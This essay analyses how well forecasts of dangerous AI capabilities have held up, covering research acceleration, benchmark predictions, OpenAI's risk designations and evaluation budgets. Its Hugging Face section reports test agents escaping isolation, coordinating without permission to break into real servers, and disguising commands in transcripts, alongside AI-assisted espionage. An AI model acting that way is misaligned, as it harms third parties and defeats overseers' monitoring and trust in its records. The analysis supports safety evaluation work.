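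Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of each. Labour must then become four to nine times as productive to raise output two- to threefold. She raises the estimate to about tenfold because researchers use up the easiest ideas first, and notes that this is close to the staff's figure of 12.

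The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the four- to ninefold range assumes that labour counts for half of research output. The range would fall to about three- to fivefold if labour counted for two-thirds, and rise to eight- to 27-fold if it counted for one-third. METR also gave the staff's figure very little weight.

Ideas getting harder to find would also work against a runaway process. Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research input (labour and experiments combined) as the one before, and that without AI the input grows just fast enough to keep the pace steady. If AI then multiplies the input by four, and the multiplier stays at four, progress at first goes four times as fast but slows as the problems get harder. Eventually the company returns to its old pace, having gained two extra doublings. A forecaster who had extended the faster slope would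 expect the crossing far too early.

For a lasting acceleration, the factor has to keep growing. If it grows b-fold with each doubling of efficiency, and b is less than two, the pace settles at

1 / (1 − log₂ b)

times the old one.

| Growth in AI's contribution per doubling of efficiency | Eventual pace |
|---|---|
| None | The old pace |
| 1.19-fold | 1.33 times the old pace |
| 1.41-fold | 2 times |
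| 1.68-fold | 4 times |
| Twofold or more | Keeps rising |

The last row describes a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic's place in the table is uncertain. Its staff's estimate of their own productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If productivity really doubled, and research input grows with the square root of labour, then input rose 1.41-fold. The pace would settle at twice the old one if efficiency doubled once between the two models, but at only 1.2 times the old one if efficiency doubled three times, in which case most of the current speed-up would fade. The mathematical model also treats experiments and labour as interchangeable, although a shortage of compute could slow even very fast researchers.

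METR looked for such limits in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the limits had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Zvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't weigh the evidence that the forecast of a loop most depends on.

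Some people who had expected little acceleration changed their minds. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and treats METR's result as strong evidence for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within one to two years. His error is a good reason to take the acceleration seriously, but it is weaker evidence for a loop, since a lasting twofold pace would have surprised him just as much.

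A developer can change its margins before settling whether automated research has created a feedback loop. If progress on a dangerous ability becomes twice as fast, the factor by which the alarm must lie below the threshold is squared. With tests every six months and nine months of work on safeguards, that factor rises from 13 to 181 when the doubling time falls from four months to two. A margin that was generous at the old pace would then run out before the safeguards were half built.

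## How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters who expected AI to speed up research only slightly in 2026 were too cautious, but other forecasts of AI ability have been too high. Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* included professional forecasts. The newsletter publisher AI Digest ran a public survey of forecasts for 2025 that also covered dangerous abilities, and Epoch AI compared the answers with what happened.

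### Scores and risk levels in 2025

The survey had 421 respondents, most of them fairly junior, with some experience in AI. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Benchmark | Best score when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
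| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

The Cybench forecast was the least accurate, at 20 points too low. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, the score rose almost twice as fast as the median respondent expected. At the expected pace, models would have reached 82% about 11 months later than they did. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen respondents gave and suspects two causes. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the exercises looked instead of extending the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous.

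The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own official risk levels during the year. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity and 65% for model autonomy (both from low to medium), and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks (from medium to high). All three happened. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), was 0.26 for these forecasts, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to show that the respondents had no skill, but they predicted the company's risk levels less accurately than test scores.

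The forecasters gave the biological question only a 30% chance, partly because they doubted that models would help non-experts much. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 did meet that standard. But OpenAI had raised the level as a precaution, so the raise doesn't show that its models gave such help.

### Biology on paper and at the bench

Biology also produced the largest error in a dated forecast. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked biologists, biosecurity experts and generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most said after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the institute's researchers then tested this with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio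 and found that o3 had matched the best team by April 2025. Most of the forecasts were therefore at least five years too late. The result doesn't depend on a developer's claims, but it covers only written questions.

The median expert had also said that such a result would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%. People who applied this reasoning would have raised their estimates about fivefold once they heard about o3. But when the institute surveyed another group later in 2025, their median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. The groups and definitions differed, and some respondents may not have known about o3. Others may have decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed before any model passed it.

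In that later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices tried to complete three core tasks with or without AI models. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Ratio |
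|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

If the 27% forecast had been right, about 21 of the 77 people with AI would have succeeded. Only four did, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists were furthest off because they greatly overestimated novices in general. Parry and colleagues caution that these groups were small. The virologists also expected the smallest relative benefit from AI, which was closer to the truth than the doubling the superforecasters expected.

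The trial results contradict the forecast success rates more clearly than they contradict the forecast ratios. Very few people in either group completed all three tasks, so the true ratio is very uncertain, and even the full group's forecast of 2.3 is possible.

After learning the results, most forecasters cut their predictions sharply. They now expect a 7% success rate with AI if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, but the result of a trial this size would typically differ from the true rate by about three points by chance. They may also have given too much weight to one result with models from mid-2025. The 2030 forecast implies that five years of better models would help only about one more novice in 17.

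### OpenAI's warnings before it raised a risk level

Developers see their next models before anyone else, so their short-range warnings ought to be better than an outsider's forecast. OpenAI has warned three times that a model might soon reach, or might already have reached, a threshold in its Preparedness Framework, and then declared that level:

- High biological capability means that a model could meaningfully help novices with basic training to create biological or chemical threats.
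- High cyber capability means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets.
- Critical cyber capability means, among other things, that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

| Level | Public warning | Declared | Notice | Basis for declaring it |
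|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 29 days | Precaution |
| High, cyber | 18 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 79 days | Precaution |
| Critical, cyber | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days | Test results |

The biology warning in OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) covered "upcoming AI models" and gave no date. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) pointed out that Anthropic had already activated extra precautions for Claude 4, so the direction was publicly known. A month after the warning, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High. It had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm, but it did have signs of a real improvement. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the agent got four out of ten questions right on a hard biology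 benchmark, compared with 1.5 for o3.

The November cyber warning is the most impressive of the three, because the evidence at the time was mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model no better at attacks than GPT-5. The new model solved none of Irregular's six hard challenges, while GPT-5 had solved one. In OpenAI's own simulated networks, however, it completed all four scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. Irregular had not made full use of a technique that lets the model keep working after its memory fills up. OpenAI expected the rapid trend to continue and models to reach High "in the near future". It rated its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High, but treated the one after that, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High.

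OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High in cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. In the system card, however, OpenAI writes that it has no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, though it can't rule this out.

A precautionary designation gives the date when the developer could no longer defend its inability claim, not a measured crossing. The claim may have become false months later, or earlier if previous tests missed something. The designation date is the one a developer needs when planning for its safety case to expire, but grading a forecast of ability requires the date of the true crossing, which nobody knows for the two High levels.

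These warnings are also hard to count as successes because OpenAI both made them and decided whether they had come true. They gave no date beyond "in the near future", so they could hardly have been proved wrong.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based the Critical warning on tests of Astra, a model that already existed, from the previous few days, so the warning was not a forecast of a future model. The Critical designation that followed had much stronger evidence than the two High ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation (*Safety overview*, 2026).

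All three notice periods are much shorter than the nine months used for safeguards in the earlier examples. They understate OpenAI's preparation, because it had already put early versions of its biology safeguards into o3 and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. But the High and Critical cyber designations were only 208 days apart. A developer that needed nine months to prepare for Critical would have had to start about two months before it declared High.

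### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems fully automate coding and then become superintelligent, all within 2027. In early 2026, its authors graded their predictions for 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace.

AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-benchVerified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. Its revenue forecast of $18 billion a year was much closer, as OpenAI was earning about $20 billion.

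Progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph, where the curve was drawn incorrectly. Someone checking only the graph would wrongly think the method had failed.

The 65% also depends on how the authors combine their results. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while treating each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They prefer categories because seven of the 15 predictions concern compute and would otherwise dominate the result. At 65%, a milestone they had expected in March 2027 would arrive in March 2028, but the choice of average can move that date by a year, from July 2027 at 84% to July 2028 at 58%.

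The AI Futures Project graded AI's contribution to research as behind schedule, mostly because it had overestimated that contribution at the start. In a reply to readers, it concedes that this may make the grade unfairly harsh. Its scenario has AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress had roughly doubled suggests that this prediction may score much better than it did in 2025, although METR measured a different quantity at a single company.

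### Trend fits against expert judgement

Pimpale and colleagues used trends to forecast the same scores as the survey on two benchmarks, for almost the same date, so the two methods can be compared fairly directly. Their high forecasts were 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench, while the survey medians were 88% and 62%. The trend forecasts were closer on both, but only by one point and four points respectively. Both methods overestimated progress on software and badly underestimated it on cybersecurity. The methods were not very independent, since many respondents would have looked at the same past scores.

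Expert forecasts differed more from trends in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked a panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

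The experts' forecast that the horizon would rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling every 216 days. That is close to the 207 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, the slowest of METR's trends. The trend since 2023 would have given 5.8 hours. At the experts' pace, the horizon would have reached Mythos's level in early December, almost seven months later than it did. The faster trend would also have been about four months late, because one model doubled the horizon at once. That model already existed when the survey opened, so part of the surprise came from the delay before METR published a result. The experts' forecast may still be right, since it is for the end of the year, but only if there is almost no further progress.

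Their longer forecast is much further from the trend. The median expert gives an even chance of an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Starting from the 1.5 hours known when the survey opened, even the 207-day doubling trend reaches eight hours in September 2027. Together, the expert medians imply more than one doubling in the last eight months of 2026, then only slightly more than one over the next three or four years. METR's data up to the survey showed no sign of a slowdown, though the experts may have good reasons to expect one.

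Epoch AI's explanation for the Cybench miss also favours trends, because some of those respondents had ignored the available trend. I think a trend fit predicts a test score about a year away at least as well as a group of informed people does, and their judgement adds most when it concerns something the trend leaves out. The laboratory trial had no trend to extend, and skill at forecasting seems to have helped more there than knowledge of virology.

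### Which forecasts get remembered

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, became known for a 2021 essay predicting the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, then lists exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022.

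People looked back at Kokotajlo's essay because so much of it had come true. If 1,000 people each publish a detailed forecast, and each has a 2% chance of looking right by luck, about 20 of them will seem unusually skilled. Kokotajlo may well be more skilled than most, but his next forecast, which predicted faster progress than occurred, is a fairer test of that than the essay that made him famous.

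Timing also distorts the record. In 2025, a forecast for 2030 could be proved too late if the event had already happened, but it couldn't yet be proved too early. Any list of long-range forecasts checked before their dates will therefore consist mostly of ones that were too slow, even if forecasters are unbiased. Williams and colleagues asked about 13 abilities. If each had an independent 10% chance of appearing by the spring of 2025, there was a 75% chance that at least one would. So one ability appearing early doesn't prove that the experts were generally too slow. But missing by five years on a test that models had already nearly passed is still a serious error, and the researchers think models have probably met a second of the 13 conditions.

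Warnings that came true are also much easier to find than those that didn't. Someone who starts from a company's designations and looks back for earlier warnings can easily miss an announcement that a threshold was near if no designation followed.

### Whether the errors lean one way

The table lists the main forecasts. The last column gives the direction and size of the error where it is possible to calculate one.

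| Question | Who forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Cybench score, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low |
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, end of 2025 | Same survey | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| OpenAI raises chemical, biological and nuclear risk to High in 2025 | Same survey | 30% chance | Yes, as a precaution | Probability 70 points below the outcome |
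| AI matches the best virology team on a written test | Experts and generalist forecasters | After 2030 | By April 2025 | At least 5 years late |
| Novices with AI complete three laboratory tasks | 77 forecasters | 27% | 5.2% | Five times too high |
| Best 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Expert panel | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Open, probably too low |
| Measurable progress in 2025 | Authors of AI 2027 | Their scenario's pace | About 65% of it | About 1.5 times too fast |
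| High biological capability | OpenAI | Upcoming models | Declared after 29 days | No date to grade |
| High cyber capability | OpenAI | Near future | Declared after 79 days | No date to grade |
| Critical cyber capability | OpenAI | Could not rule it out | Declared after 25 days | Not a forecast |

Earlier forecasts erred in both directions, and the errors depended more on the subject than on whether the forecaster was optimistic or pessimistic about AI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written biology tests and cyber exercises. They overestimated what novices would achieve in a laboratory, and also the SWE-bench score, which was already above 70% and had little room left to rise.

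In cybersecurity, the survey's Cybench forecast and the UK AI Security Institute's older trends both underestimated how fast models would improve. A developer with a cyber inability claim therefore has more reason to shorten its forecast than to lengthen it. If the Cybench error applied again, a claim forecast to expire in 18 months would expire in about nine. That correction comes from one benchmark in one year, so it is better suited to checking whether safeguards would be ready in time than to replacing the central estimate.

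## Forecasts compared with direct observation

Instead of forecasting, a developer can test each model at release, retest it later with better tools, monitor its use for incidents, and drop the inability claim once the dangerous ability appears. This approach requires no estimate of doubling time and no assumptions about models that don't exist yet. The table compares these three kinds of observation with a trend forecast as sources of warning.

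| Warning | How early it comes | Why it may miss | Why it may be a false alarm | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend forecast | Months or years before the model exists | A trend break, or an ability the indicator doesn't measure | Progress slows, or the threshold is too low | The probability of a crossing by some date |
| Test at release | After training, before public use | Weak elicitation or narrow tasks | Cheating, leaked answers, or exercises easier than real attacks | What the model did under test conditions |
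| Later retest | Months after release | The same, but with better tools | The same | How much new tools and prompts have added |
| Incident | After the harm has begun | Nobody tried, or nobody noticed | Someone credits the model with work that people did | That the ability exists outside the test |

Observation is much better at proving an ability than at ruling one out. A model that breaks into a well-defended network once has that ability, whatever its benchmark scores were, but a model that fails a thousand times may still succeed with a better prompt or a more patient user.

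Nobody has good figures for how often each kind of warning is wrong. Forecasts for cyber exercises in 2025 would have warned too late, and forecasts for novices in the laboratory would have raised a false alarm. When a test misses an ability, nobody knows until someone finds that ability. False alarms are also hard to count, because developers respond to a worrying result by adding safeguards, and if no harm follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards were necessary. For example, OpenAI's two precautionary High designations may have been correct or premature.

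### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its programming tool Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that was trying to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. People chose the targets and built the software around the model, which then did 80–90% of the work. The operators stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

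The campaign showed that a model could carry out most stages of a real intrusion under light supervision, but the attack was not fully autonomous. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so somebody had to check its work. The 80–90% figure is the model's share of the work, which is different from how much it helped. A skilled state group might have got into the same organisations more slowly without it, and the campaign provides little evidence of what a novice could do.

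Four months earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had forecast in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely in that period and that skilled attackers would stay involved while automating parts of the work. The campaign fits this forecast quite well. Anthropic's own tests had shown cyber ability doubling in six months. The company had expected further progress but was struck by how quickly attackers used it on a large scale.

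No explicit inability claim failed here, because Anthropic hadn't made one that was specific enough. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, states that company policy set no formal threshold for cyber ability. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench exercises and Opus 4 solved 16, with an exercise counted as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. The card describes two levels of cyber danger. At the lower level, AI lets elite attackers work on many targets in parallel. At the higher level, it lets states with few resources operate like the best attackers in the world. Anthropic said only that Opus 4.1 was below the higher level, but a state-backed group attacking thirty organisations looks much more like the lower one.

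Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts and notified victims. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after the first detection. If ability doubles every six months, it grows by about a quarter in two months, so the delay did little harm to forecasts, but it mattered more to organisations that could have been defending themselves.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

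In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents got around both restrictions and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and 700 of them worked together on the attack.

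In this incident, the models found previously unknown flaws in real systems and combined them into an attack that no person directed. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) noted that tests by the UK AI Security Institute had already shown models sustaining long cyber operations, and concluded that these abilities "do apply in real-world settings". A forecast based on simulated attacks has to assume that abilities shown in tests carry over to real systems, and the incident is evidence for that assumption for this type of attack.

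Two days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol and the smaller model Terra were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". The break-in doesn't clearly refute this. The statement covered the released models, and a different model did most of the damage, although Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data. Hugging Face also may not count as a hardened target. In August, OpenAI still rated Sol High, not Critical.

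The agents' cooperation is a more serious problem for the claim. According to OpenAI, the agents achieved much more by pooling their work than any single agent could have. An inability claim has to hold however people use the model, so a developer can't support it by testing one copy at a time if hundreds of copies can do more together. OpenAI had warned of something like this when it previewed Sol, writing that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools.

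The NCSC's forecast also looks worse after July 2026 than it did after the espionage campaign. A single event can't disprove a forecast that called such attacks "unlikely", and the NCSC had added that technical surprise was likely. But anyone who had planned for no automated attacks before 2027 would have been wrong by about six months.

The timeline shows how much OpenAI could have known before the break-in. The dates come from OpenAI's account, except for the June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes.

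| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | −60 |
| Late May | An internal team sees unauthorised messages and internet access | about −45 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the tests continue | −14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes cyber tests | −6 |
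| 11 July | Agents run their own code on Hugging Face's servers | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | +5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | +9 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | +10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the independent investigators publish their reports | +46 |

The public learned of this incident much faster than it had of the espionage campaign. But OpenAI staff had seen the first signs more than six weeks before the attack. The people who handled the July outage didn't know what those signs meant. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. More monitoring alone would not have fixed this, because the monitoring had worked at least once and somebody had decided that the alert didn't matter.

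Based on later tests, OpenAI now believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. That would support a safety case built on control, but not an inability claim.

### What tests and monitoring overlook

A benchmark score can miss an ability that a model has. ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed while they were attacking Hugging Face. Someone who saw only the scores would have counted these tasks as evidence of inability. The attack didn't improve the scores either, although it was far more impressive hacking than many of the tasks.

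Elicitation is often incomplete for practical reasons. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic ran only automated tests. It ran no trials with human participants, did not have experts try to misuse the model, and relied on outside assessments of the previous version. This was a reasonable way to save effort because Opus 4.1 was a small step, but a series of small steps tested this way could add up to a large one.

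Tests also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. A set that small can demonstrate an ability but provides only weak evidence that a model lacks it. If a weaker model tried each task once and failed all 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

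Public tests usually cover models at release, but the model that mainly drove the break-in was never meant for release. OpenAI began training it in May or June, and outsiders first heard of it on 21 July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the incident to growing risks from developing and testing models internally. Outside evaluators can narrow this gap if a company gives them access, as Anthropic has done with METR, but there are few such evaluators. Business Standard reports that METR had about 35 employees and couldn't hire enough researchers despite raising plenty of money.

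The absence of incidents is even weaker evidence. Suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance that a model in public use has a dangerous ability, and that a model with this ability would cause a detectable incident once every two years on average. Six months without an incident would lower the 30% only to 25%, because a model with the ability would still have a 78% chance of causing no detectable incident in that time. The absence of incidents is also informative only if someone is monitoring for them. Anthropic can watch how people use Claude, but not how they use other companies' models. Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had hacked real systems during testing, but Axios notes that they said so in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

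Later investigation can fill only some of these gaps. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In about 7% of the transcripts they studied, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. Cotra calls the examples small and fairly obvious, but can't rule out better-hidden ones or successful editing of the logs after 13 July. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If models get better at falsifying records, investigators will need more than the models' own transcripts to establish what happened.

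### How a limited budget delays detection

Evaluators can also miss a crossing because they can't afford the hardest tasks. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated this in a short paper for the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The simulation has four steps:

1. Bova extended METR's trend, with a doubling time of about seven months, to predict the ability of AI systems every three months from 2025 to 2030. Each system follows a logistic curve with the same slope, the average of the slopes in METR's data.
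2. Bova estimated the cost of testing from the same data. A task that takes people twice as long costs roughly twice as much to run.
3. A full evaluation contains tasks across the range from a 90% to a 10% chance of success. When the budget is too small, the evaluators leave out the hardest tasks first.
4. The simulation repeats these evaluations many times and records whether, and how late, they detect that a system has crossed the threshold. The threshold is a 50% time horizon of 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days.

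Bova compared two ways of estimating ability from the results. METR's logistic estimator gives the 50% time horizon. The other method, which Bova calls "business as usual", sums the success rates at each difficulty level, giving harder levels more weight. Its alarm level is 62.5, roughly what a model at the threshold would score on a full evaluation.

The logistic estimator still detected the crossing at about the right time after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With a smaller budget, it detected the crossing late, and often had not detected it by 2030.

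A small invented test with five levels shows why. Tasks at each level are four times as long as those at the level below, and each level's weight is its number. A model at the threshold solves 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10% of the tasks at the five levels. Its weighted score is 5.4, so the alarm is set there. Evaluators then run out of money and drop levels, starting with the highest. The delays assume that ability doubles every seven months.

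| Levels tested | Share of the full cost | Score of a model at the threshold | Highest possible score | Delay of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 100% | 5.4 | 15 | None |
| 1–4 | 25% | 4.9 | 10 | 3 months |
| 1–3 | 6% | 3.9 | 6 | 22 months |
| 1–2 | 1.5% | 2.4 | 3 | The alarm never goes off |

The weighted score falls because the missing tasks carried the most weight, even though the model is the same. A logistic curve puts the 50% point at level 3 in every row. In the last row, that point is extrapolated, because nobody tested level 3.

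This advantage is partly built into the simulation. The success rates of Bova's simulated systems follow a logistic curve exactly, so the logistic estimator can't be wrong about the shape. But Bova noticed that the slopes of real models vary considerably, and Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. The simulation also leaves out poor elicitation, which would lower both estimates, and Bova proposes to add it in future work. The advice to use the logistic estimator still seems right to me for a shortened test, provided that the evaluators also report how far the estimate lies beyond the tasks they ran.

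### Using a forecast to interpret a test

A forecast and a test result are more useful together, because the chance that a model has an ability despite testing negative depends on how likely the ability was beforehand. If a forecast gives a 30% chance that a new model is past the capability threshold, then about 300 of 1,000 such models would be past it. A test that detects 80% of crossings would miss 60 of them. If there are no false alarms, the other 700 models would all test negative too. So 60 of the 760 models that test negative, or about 8%, would be past the threshold.

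If the forecast gives 60% instead, the test misses 120 of 600 dangerous models, and 400 harmless ones pass. Now about 23% of the models with a clean result are dangerous. In general, if p is the forecast probability and s is the chance that the test detects a crossing, the probability that remains after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

| Forecast chance of a crossing | After a clean test that detects 80% | After a clean test that detects 95% |
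|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 8% | 2% |
| 60% | 23% | 7% |
| 90% | 64% | 31% |

The same clean result therefore supports a weaker claim for a model later on the trend, and the claim can weaken quickly. In the earlier forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which treated a 20-hour horizon as if it were the threshold, the chance of crossing it rises from 30% to 60% in about twelve weeks.

If a developer accepts at most a 5% chance that a model with a clean result is past the threshold, it can rely on the 80% test only while the forecast is below 21%. It can rely on the 95% test until the forecast reaches 51%, which in the same example happens about three months later. The developer can compare this extra time from better elicitation with the time it needs to build safeguards.

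The detection rate is hard to know. One way to estimate it is to retest older models with today's methods and see how often the original tests missed an ability. Two clean results would reduce the 30% to under 2% if the tests were independent, but if both used the same weak prompts, the second adds almost nothing and the probability stays near 8%. The formula also double-counts evidence if the forecast comes from earlier scores on the same test, since poor elicitation would make both the forecast and the new result too low.

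A forecast can also help staff decide what to do about an ambiguous alert. Suppose an alert like the one on 27 June is five times as likely if agents can break out of their test environment as it is if they can't. After the alert, someone who had thought the ability 5% likely would put it at 21%, while someone who had thought it 40% likely would put it at 77%. At 77%, it would be hard to justify letting the test continue.

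### Whether a forecast can carry a safety claim

Critics such as Barnett and Thiergart consider forecasts of dangerous abilities too unreliable to justify a safety claim. The wide intervals support this view, as does the Hugging Face break-in, because no published trend measured how well agents would cooperate without permission. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or one with several helpers. She now thinks that within six months, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her prediction shows the weakness of forecasting from incidents, because it depends on another jump as large as the last one, and a doubling time can't be calculated from a single jump.

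Forecasts do better when later observation can correct them quickly. Before releasing Sol, OpenAI had it write new replies in past GPT-5.5 conversations and used them to forecast how often it would produce forbidden content in public use. When the company ran the same simulation for GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. Millions of conversations make that check possible. A forecast of when a model could attack a power grid must go uncorrected for much longer.

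A developer that is willing to wait can put safeguards in place after it observes a capability. This partly answers defenders of forecasting, who argue that observation comes too late when safeguards take months. OpenAI, for example, was still developing Astra when tests in August raised concerns. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and delayed parts of the development and release. But the wait lasts as long as the safeguards take, and a company would find a delay of nine months much harder to accept than one of a few weeks.

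Waiting for test results also didn't protect Hugging Face, because the harm happened during the test that was supposed to measure the danger. For that kind of risk, the developer needs secure test environments before it knows what the model can do, so it has to act on a forecast. The forecast needn't be precise for this purpose, because if it is too early, the company has just secured its test systems sooner than necessary. But if a developer relies on a forecast to release a model without an adequate test, and the forecast is wrong, members of the public suffer the consequences. I think a loose forecast is an acceptable reason to prepare, but not an acceptable substitute for testing the model.
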